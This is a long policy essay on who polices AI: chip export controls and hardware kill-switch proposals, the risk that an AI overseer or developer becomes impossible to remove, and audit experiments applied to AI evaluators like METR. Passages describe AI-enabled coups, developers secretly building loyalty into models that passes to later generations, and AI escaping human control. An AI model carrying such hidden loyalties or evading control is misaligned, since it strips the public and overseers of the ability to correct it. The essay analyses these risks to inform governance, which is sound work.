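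Nvidia has restricted its customers' use of chips before. In 2021, it sold graphics cards that slowed to about half speed when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It said it wanted to leave more cards for gamers, but it also sold a separate line of cards to miners. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by 2022 outsiders had found ways around it on most of the others. A government that relied on a similar limit for safety would face opponents with much more money than the people who got around Nvidia's.

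### What Washington has used its control for

US chip policy has changed direction several times since early 2025, and safety explains few of the changes. In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It reversed the decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences, an arrangement that did not reduce any danger the sales posed.

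In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25%. Under the Commerce Department's rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) the next month, the department reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Some of the conditions concern security, such as requirements that buyers screen remote users of the chips and that exporters list remote users from China and several other countries.

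Other conditions protect American customers. Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay any American orders, and can ship China at most half as many chips as they ship for use in the United States. The rule's stated aims include maintaining America's "technological superiority".

An independent laboratory must also test a sample of the chips in the United States before they go to China. H200s made in Taiwan must therefore enter the country first, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that they incur a 25% tariff on entry. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this route lets the government tax the chips as imports. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter ending 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full price, it would have raised about $600 million.

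The officials who issue the licences have not had much independence. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. In November, the bureau issued the much stricter rule on rented chips. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. As with the AI testing bodies, the main pressure on the agency seems to have come from the politicians above it.

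The export controls restrain one competitor on behalf of another without restraining the competition itself. They may still make the world safer. Supporters argue that if China is further behind, American companies can slow down and be careful without losing their lead. But the rules don't require them to, and a company with a bigger lead can also use it to go faster.

### What Beijing made of it

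In July 2025, soon after the United States again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had back doors. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking built into exported chips, and American experts who had said that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches, and that adding any would help hackers.

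The regulator published no evidence of a hidden control. It may have wanted an excuse to steer Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, and the authorities were soon discouraging purchases of the H20. But the fear had some basis, because a buyer can't easily inspect a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Two months earlier, members of Congress had also given Beijing a reason to distrust the chips by introducing a bill, which hadn't passed, to make tracking compulsory.

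On 16 October 2026, China also published a draft of its own controls, which would ban or restrict exports of 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Any government might want to protect those, but the draft also covers advanced methods of designing AI chips. Twelve of the 40 technologies concern solar power, which China dominates and which has little to do with AI safety.

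China's commerce ministry presents the revision of its export controls as routine and not aimed at any country (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026)). The draft distinguishes handing over technology from providing a service, and would leave some digital services outside the controls on large models (EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026)). The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could therefore keep expanding abroad while Beijing gained more oversight of critical systems. Foreign customers would depend on services that Chinese companies could withdraw, much as Claude's customers depend on Anthropic.

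### Do chokepoints last once a government uses them?

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how this kind of power arises. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers want to connect where others already have. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

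One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began obtaining SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT cut off many Iranian banks. In about a decade, governments went from using the network to find terrorists to using it against a country's economy.

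Unlike a user of a bank messaging system, a buyer who already has a chip doesn't need to stay connected to the seller, so export controls can block future shipments but can't do much about chips already delivered. Building renewable licences into the hardware would make enforcement much more effective, because smuggled chips would eventually stop working. It would also make every lawful buyer permanently dependent on whoever issued the licences.

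Farrell and Newman expected targeted states to look for ways around the hubs, and many have tried. Russia began building its own bank-messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians threatened to cut it off from SWIFT. Getting people to use an alternative is evidently much harder than setting one up. European governments set up a channel for trade with Iran in 2019, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it.

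Satellites are a closer comparison. In 1999, the United States put commercial satellites under its arms-export rules. A European manufacturer responded by advertising satellites without controlled American parts, and several flew on Chinese rockets. It stopped making the claim when some of the American parts turned out to be controlled. American satellite makers lost market share during those years, though a slump in the telecoms industry makes it hard to say how much the rules contributed. Congress loosened the rules in 2013.

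China set up a large national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main US controls on AI chips, so the controls can't be the only reason it wants its own supply. But they have probably made the effort more urgent. The best evidence is China's response after Washington relaxed them. Around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them. Beijing may have been holding out for better terms, but it was clearly willing to go without a lot of chips in the meantime.

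China is still some way from making its own versions of the chip technology it can't buy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but that it had not yet produced working chips. American control is therefore likely to remain useful for several years, but each use of it in a trade dispute gives China another reason to build its own supply chain. By the time the two countries wanted a treaty that relied on monitoring chips, the United States might no longer control enough of the supply. A second supply chain would make such a treaty harder to enforce, but it would also prevent any single government from cutting off everyone else.

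### What Congress is about to decide

Congress is close to writing some of these controls into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) notes that he had never signalled his support before. Beijing had already denounced the measures in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

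The main bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. This is stricter than the present policy, but it would also reduce the president's room for self-interested bargaining, because the president couldn't offer to license those sales in exchange for magnets or a share of the revenue. The president could still make such deals over the H200.

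The Chip Security Act, by contrast, would give officials more discretion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year, the commerce secretary would have to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. The secretary would choose the mechanism, such as periodic inspections or location checks. Rehman objects that inspections at regular intervals give smugglers time to hide the evidence, and that the deadlines are too long.

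The mechanism's stated purpose is to detect diversion, so the quoted text doesn't plainly authorise an off-switch. But the text allows mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, and some designs that can report a chip's location could later do more. The third bill, the MATCH Act, is meant to get allies such as the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China as tightly as the United States does.

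### Could the controls be confined to safety?

One safeguard is to limit a chip's control mechanism to one narrow function, which might be signing answers to location requests. Aarne, Fist and Withers argue in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that chips can help enforce rules without secret monitoring or back doors. If the manufacturer fixed the function permanently in the hardware, no later government could turn it into an off-switch without making new chips, but nobody could repair a flaw in it either. If a firmware update could change the function, buyers would have to trust whoever writes the updates. Even the narrowest design wouldn't stop a government from blocking a company's next shipment for political reasons.

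Inspectors could also learn less. A location check could confirm that a chip is still in an approved country without revealing where it is. In principle, a developer could also use cryptography to prove that a training project stayed below a limit without revealing the model or its data, although this is much harder than proving a location. These methods would protect trade secrets and make a registry less useful to spies. But they wouldn't stop a powerful state from setting the limit at a level that suited its own developers, as the nuclear powers did with their cut-off date.

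Several governments could share control, so that no single one could disable another's chips. Suppose five governments hold keys and any four must agree to act. If the chips need regular renewal to keep working, any two governments can shut them all down by refusing to sign. If the chips keep working until four governments vote to disable them, any two can protect a cheat by voting no. In general, when k of n governments must agree, n − k + 1 of them can block a decision. The negotiators therefore have to decide whether a wrongful shutdown is worse than a failure to act. Shared keys also wouldn't stop the five from colluding against everyone else, or stop a government that controls a chip factory from secretly making chips without the lock.

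Laws could limit how officials use the data and the money, for example by barring them from passing location records to a company's competitors or changing the terms of a licence in exchange for payment. The 2018 law behind the export controls already forbids officials from charging a fee for considering a licence application, but it did not prevent the 15% deal. Nvidia and AMD wanted the licences, so they had little reason to sue.

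That law also exempts export controls from the usual requirement to consult the public first, and from most ordinary review by the courts. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule took effect three days after officials made it public, while the comment period runs until January. Acting quickly is useful when a warning would let buyers stockpile chips. But a Malaysian data centre has less chance of overturning these rules than the maker of the Hush-A-Phone had of overturning AT&T's, even though that company waited years for a hearing before it won in court.

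## Could AI make a self-serving overseer impossible to remove?

The officials who control chip exports are hard to challenge in court, but voters can still replace the government they work for. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could remove even that check. Their argument, extended to a policer of AI, has four premises:

1. Rulers have always needed many other people, such as soldiers, officials and workers, and those people could refuse to cooperate.
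2. AI could eventually do those people's work.
3. Whoever controlled the most capable AI could then ignore the kind of refusal that stopped earlier abusers of power.
4. An overseer that can hold back everyone else's AI would be well placed to become that controller.

If all four are true, an agency or project created to make AI safer could become one that nobody can remove.

The best-known case for the first three premises is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Davidson also discusses it in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, adds slower routes to power, such as a company growing rich enough to ignore governments.

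### The people a ruler needs

In March 1920, rebel troops took Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp the new head of the German government. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers held a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, lawmakers voted down the decree within hours, and Yoon lost office the following spring.

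But people often obey. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 without AI. A ruler needs only enough soldiers and officials to control everybody else, and can pay or frighten them into obeying. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. AI might reduce the number of people a ruler needs from thousands to almost none.

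Software already does some officials' work. Until 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used simple software, with little human checking, to bill people who had received welfare payments. A court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Officials examining each case might have noticed the error or objected to it. Automation removed that check, but a legal challenge still ended the scheme.

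Armies have gone less far. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and robotic vehicles, but people steered the machines remotely and could have refused. The US military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in its conflict with Iran, but during its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department denied wanting weapons that operate without human involvement. For now, AI mostly helps soldiers and officials instead of replacing them.

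Forecasts of when that might change aren't much use. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047. They gave the same odds for every human occupation by 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 69-year gap suggests that the researchers didn't have a settled view. Besides, someone planning a coup would only need AI to replace the people who might refuse at the crucial moment, not to do every human task.

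The AI would also have to obey the overseer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could get AI that helps it take power. A head of state could openly demand military and government systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. A developer could secretly build in loyalty to itself or to someone else. 80,000 Hours adds that a secret loyalty might pass from each generation of AI to the next. Or a few people could keep the best systems for weapons design, strategy and hacking to themselves.

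If AI remains hard to control, a would-be dictator has reason to worry that it will turn on him too. Better methods for making AI do what its owner wants would remove that worry. They would reduce the risk of AI seizing power, but would also make AI more useful to a person who wanted to seize power, unless it also refused illegal orders.

### How far ahead is anyone?

Control of the best AI matters much less if courts, journalists and rival companies have AI that is nearly as good. In late 2026 they did, among models the public could use. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, eight ahead of Google's best model. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed a newer Google model at 60, two points above Opus 5.5's October score. Google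 was still third, because OpenAI had a model about two points higher and Anthropic had retaken first place.

Open-weight models are also close. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), give other estimates:

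| Source | What it compares | How far open models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Semafor | Cyber skills, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is longest in cyber skills, which would probably matter more than general ability in a seizure of power. Artificial Analysis also found that the gap grew from three points to 12 when it revised its tests in October to rely mostly on private ones, so the older tests may have overstated open models' abilities. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14.

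All these figures leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that a developer may have reached a given score in private long before the public saw it. The delay can be short. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach all paying users within days. But Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking skills. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had each found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The best models can therefore be well ahead of anything the public can test, although in this case two competitors had separately developed models with this ability.

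A lag measured in months could also come to understate the leader's advantage. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports growing fears that AI will soon be able to train a more powerful successor by itself, perhaps as early as summer 2027. If this made the leader's AI improve ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The followers would normally speed up too when they reached the same point three months later, so the lead would last only if the leader used those months to stop them.

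### From overseer to ruler

A company that wanted to stop its rivals would have to sabotage them, buy them or persuade a government to act. An overseer with the right powers could order them to stop, and they might obey because they thought the order was about safety. Legal authority could therefore turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, which is the best argument for the fourth premise. An overseer could also ban open-weight models, the closest substitute available to everyone else. Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

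A regulator that only tests and blocks models has no AI workforce of its own. Its officials could delay a company for bad reasons, but they would need help from a developer, the army or the president to seize a country. The danger is much greater if the same people run the leading AI and decide who else may build it.

80,000 Hours describes such a body in an invented scenario. The US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. One company gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. Within a few years, the company's systems write most proposals and evaluate the options, subtly favouring the company. Its executives could seize the council by force but don't need to. The scenario isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it shows how ordinary regulatory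 capture could end in something much closer to a coup.

80,000 Hours also warns that more government oversight could make a takeover by a company harder but one by officials easier. The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department illustrates the risk from officials, and Stead and Hobbs call it a "warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. But Anthropic was able to refuse the department, and a court struck down some of the penalties, so the usual checks still had some force.

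### If nobody restrains the competition

Some fear instead that having no overseer would be even more dangerous. Competing companies may cut corners on safety, and an AI system that escaped human control could be harder to remove than any official. 80,000 Hours ranks an AI takeover as a more pressing problem than power concentration. It accepts that a sole developer would have less reason to skimp on safety, and that fewer people would then have access to tools for making biological weapons. But it argues that regulation and international agreements could reduce these dangers without giving anyone a monopoly, and that a struggle to become the sole developer could make everyone more reckless.

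Competition could also push the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an "evolutionary future" and gives farming as a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers outnumbered the hunter-gatherers and gradually displaced them. If AI systems that can copy and modify themselves someday make most decisions, competition might similarly favour traits that make them better at their jobs, and they could lose any others.

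Assadi thinks three things could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that win competitions but make life worse. States could coordinate closely enough to do the same without one. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

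If each safeguard has a 50% chance of appearing when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of such a future is at least 12.5%. Getting that probability below 1% takes about 80% confidence in each safeguard. Assadi argues only that ruling out such a future takes a lot of confidence, and doesn't defend a particular number.

The formula depends on the assumption that nothing else would work. For a long time, competition may stay weak enough to leave societies some choice. Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though this probably makes their economies less competitive. An evolutionary future might also be good, a question Assadi leaves open.

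Even if Assadi is right, that doesn't mean we should create a powerful overseer. Assadi warns that moving towards a world government raises the risk of global tyranny, and suggests that coordination among states may be a more promising way to limit competition.

A company could also gain the power to suppress its competitors without anyone appointing it to do so. 80,000 Hours describes how the first company to automate AI research might get so far ahead that it could earn trillions of dollars a year and outgrow the rest of the economy. Refusing to appoint an overseer might therefore just leave the role to that company.

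### One national project or several?

People who accept both fears often disagree about whether the United States should merge its leading AI efforts into one. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests the government might be able to centralise the work under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) calls the idea a "suicide race".

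Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging the Western projects would end racing between those companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. A merger would also end some useful competition, since companies now have reasons to expose one another's failures and to look more responsible than their rivals.

Pooling chips in a single project could ease or intensify the race with China. It might lengthen America's lead and give the country time to be careful. But China might pool its own chips or blockade Taiwan, and American politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it hard to slow down. The effect on the risk of theft is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and probably better security, but foreign spies would try harder to get in.

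The effect of a merger on power is clearer. The merged project would have more resources than any one company and closer ties to the president, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice a secret loyalty in its models. The merger would also remove most of the organisations that could act as AI's version of the parliament of genes.

The government could require the project to sell access to its models, or forbid it to lobby, but Forethought asks what would make the project follow such rules once it was very powerful. As a monopoly, it would have no competitors to take its customers, so it may lose nothing if it stops selling its best models.

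Forethought concludes, though it is very unsure, that merging competing AI projects would probably do more harm than good. The argument about power is convincing, but the claim that governments can regulate several competing projects looks weaker than it did in 2024, because Congress still hasn't acted.

Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported in June that US officials were considering a public stake in AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs shouldn't control something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both government control and ownership. Full nationalisation would make a takeover by executives less likely, but it would put every leading model within one president's reach. A minority stake would change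 much less, because the companies could stay separate.

### How would anyone know that control had become lasting?

AT&T kept its hold on telephone equipment for decades, and then lost it. Stead and Hobbs reserve the term "extreme" for power that most people can no longer meaningfully contest or reverse. They list five ways AI could make power last that long, and each would leave different evidence:

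| What could make control last | What would show it happening |
|---|---|
| The leader no longer needs generals, senior officials or a board | AI carries out an important order after those people refuse |
| The public's work no longer matters | A general strike barely affects the government's income or services |
| Rivals can't catch up | The lead keeps growing for years, including in unreleased models |
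| AI preserves the leader's values | New models keep a loyalty that a later government tries to remove |
| Society can't do without the leader's AI | Banks, hospitals and the army have nothing else to switch to |

So far, the narrow gaps between AI developers in 2026 are evidence against a lasting lead. Hardware is more concentrated than AI development. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia accounted for 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But these companies compete with one another and answer to courts, so their market shares alone don't show that any of them has escaped control.

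The clearest proof that AI had made an overseer impossible to remove would be a ruler or company that lost an election or a court case and carried on anyway, using AI to do the work of everyone who quit. By then it would be too late to do much, so earlier signs are more useful even though they are less conclusive. One such sign is a growing gap between the models a developer uses and those it lets others test.

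Estimates of the risk are rough. 80,000 Hours calls the probability of extreme power concentration "high enough to be very concerning" but far from guaranteed. In a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remained. These were guesses made long before modern AI, but they depend heavily on whether people living under a bad government would still have other countries to compare it with.

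## What has kept policers in check, and would it work for AI?

Governments and villages tried to keep their policers honest long before AI. They have audited officials, changed who pays inspectors, set up rival regulators and given agencies expiry dates. Economists have tested a few of these remedies in large experiments, but never on an overseer whose AI was much better than its critics' AI.

### Who pays the auditor

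In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Each factory used to choose its auditor and pay for the report. Some auditors sold reports for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than it cost to take the measurements, even though they needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

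For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Other plants paid an average of 24,000. Engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

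Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the standard. The changes cut false reports by 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were more honest where the new rules applied. This suggests that the old system's problem wasn't mainly that it attracted dishonest firms. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000 rupees, while the average fee rose by only 21,000, so the firms weren't simply being honest in return for higher pay.

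The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. Surprise checks would do little if lenient auditors still won more business, and plants could easily bribe even better-paid auditors if nobody checked the readings.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work among its staff, check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, much the same access as its employees. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026)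 wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that gave Anthropic a veto, though the company didn't use it or redact anything.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands. Some of METR's staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through RAND to a charity whose main donors invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end its arrangement with METR at any time.

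Karpf adds that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them there. He expects that evaluators paid a fraction of what the people at the next desk earn will end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the plan to the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's misleading accounts.

METR replies to part of this on its website. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier developers' employees, but it does accept significant free use of the companies' models. Anthropic agrees in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

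Gyges shows that METR has ties to Anthropic, but not that the ties have moved its conclusions in Anthropic's favour, as Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture would require. In May, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its own conclusion. METR's evaluators agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

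On the same day, two weeks before Anthropic's planned share sale, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this estimate with Amodei's calls to slow down. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, although some investors may have liked it.

Capture is therefore unproven, but that doesn't settle whether METR should be the evaluator. An evaluator should have to meet a stricter standard to be chosen than to be cleared of corruption, just as a judge steps aside from a relative's case without waiting for proof of bias.

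Secrecy is a more immediate problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason if you're worried about a race, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead. METR was at least able to tell readers that the redactions had happened and mattered. A government evaluator with the right to see everything could check whether they were justified.

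The work was small. It took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and involved some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

A version closer to Gujarat's would have every frontier developer pay into a fund. A public body would pick evaluators at random from a list of qualified candidates, and another team would repeat a random fifth of the tests. If an assessment cost $5 million, repeating a fifth of it would add about $1 million, which these companies could easily afford. Finding enough qualified people would be harder. Companies could also try to capture whoever kept the list, for instance by getting friendly consultancies added to it.

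Surprise checks also need a right answer to check against. The colleges in Gujarat could check the auditors' readings because they measured the same pollutants in the same places. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR staff member Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Until there are, two honest evaluators could disagree and nobody would know which one had done a poor job.

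### Auditing the officials

Regulators also need auditors. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Engineers estimated what each road should have cost to work out how much money was missing. A project normally had a 4% chance of a government audit, but officials in about half of the villages were told in advance that an audit was certain. In those villages, 19.2% of spending was missing, compared with 27.7% in the others.

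People often considered the auditing agency itself corrupt, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of economists who run such experiments. Auditors can evidently be useful even when people suspect them of corruption. But nearly a fifth of the money still went missing, and the officials facing audits gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives.

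Olken also encouraged villagers to monitor the projects themselves, which made little difference on average. Anonymous comment forms worked only when schools handed them out, so that local officials couldn't control who got them. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalyzed the experiment and found that villagers reduced the losses where there was no audit but had no effect where there was one, perhaps because they left the work to the auditors. An official AI auditor might likewise lead journalists and independent researchers to pay less attention.

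Brazil tried audits on a much larger scale. From 2003 to 2015, the federal government chose municipalities by lottery and examined how they had spent federal money. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan reported in 2008 that mayors lost votes when damaging audits were published before an election, especially in towns with a local radio station. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely. They attribute most of the reduction to fear of penalties other than losing an election. The sample covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*.

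Missing spending in Indonesia fell by about 30% from its original level, a much bigger effect than Brazil's. But the Indonesian study measured the effect of officials knowing that their current project would be audited, while the Brazilian study measured how much of an audit's effect remained afterwards. Regular audits would probably do more to keep an AI regulator honest than one big investigation after a scandal.

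The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could re-examine a random sample of the regulator's decisions. Random selection would prevent a president from having auditors investigate only officials who had annoyed him. The auditors would need to check refusals as well as approvals. If they looked only for dangerous models that the regulator had approved, officials, like the drug reviewers Carpenter described, would have even more reason to delay everything.

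A government can also get rid of its auditors. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who audit and investigate federal departments from within. A judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't give them their jobs back. The head of the Government Accountability Office is safer, with a 15-year term and protection from dismissal by the president.

### Monitors who answer to the people they watch

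The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations, sometimes for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the monitors in the long-lasting systems were either users themselves or answerable to the users. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine. On many irrigation systems, farmers took water in turn, so the farmer whose turn came next had good reason to watch the one before, and doing so took almost no effort.

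Around 1980, Robert Wade found that some villages in southern India hired their own men to share out canal water fairly, and paid them through a levy on the farmers. The state's canal engineers, who answered to politicians and superiors rather than to the farmers, often took bribes from them, partly to recover what they had paid to get their posts. In 2010, Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 studies of shared resources and found good support for most of Ostrom's principles, including the one that monitors should answer to the resource's users. But these were case studies, so well-run villages may simply have been better at choosing monitors.

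Gujarat's auditors also answered to the factories they monitored, and they lied. The difference is that overgrazing hurts the herders themselves, while a factory's pollution mostly hurts other people. A monitor who answered only to AI companies would therefore resemble a Gujarat auditor more than a Swiss cow-counter.

Companies can police one another well if one company's failure hurts them all. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's reactors. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that it worked because another bad accident anywhere could have ended the industry. The institute also had the backing of a government regulator that could close plants.

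AI companies share some of that risk, but the winner of an AI race might expect to gain more than it would lose from public anger. The companies could also agree to go easy on one another, or use inspections to learn each other's plans. A joint monitor would therefore need directors who represent the people an accident would harm, and the companies would need to have no say in choosing those directors.

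### More than one regulator

State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks. Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues compared the two supervisors' ratings of the same banks in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners. Banks in the more lenient states failed more often, so the federal examiners were probably catching real problems. But having two supervisors was expensive, and the state examiners partly undid the federal downgrades by raising the ratings again.

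Having several regulators helps less if a company can choose among them. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the federal Office of Thrift Supervision, which relied on fees from the companies it supervised. Countrywide was in serious trouble within months, and Congress later abolished the office.

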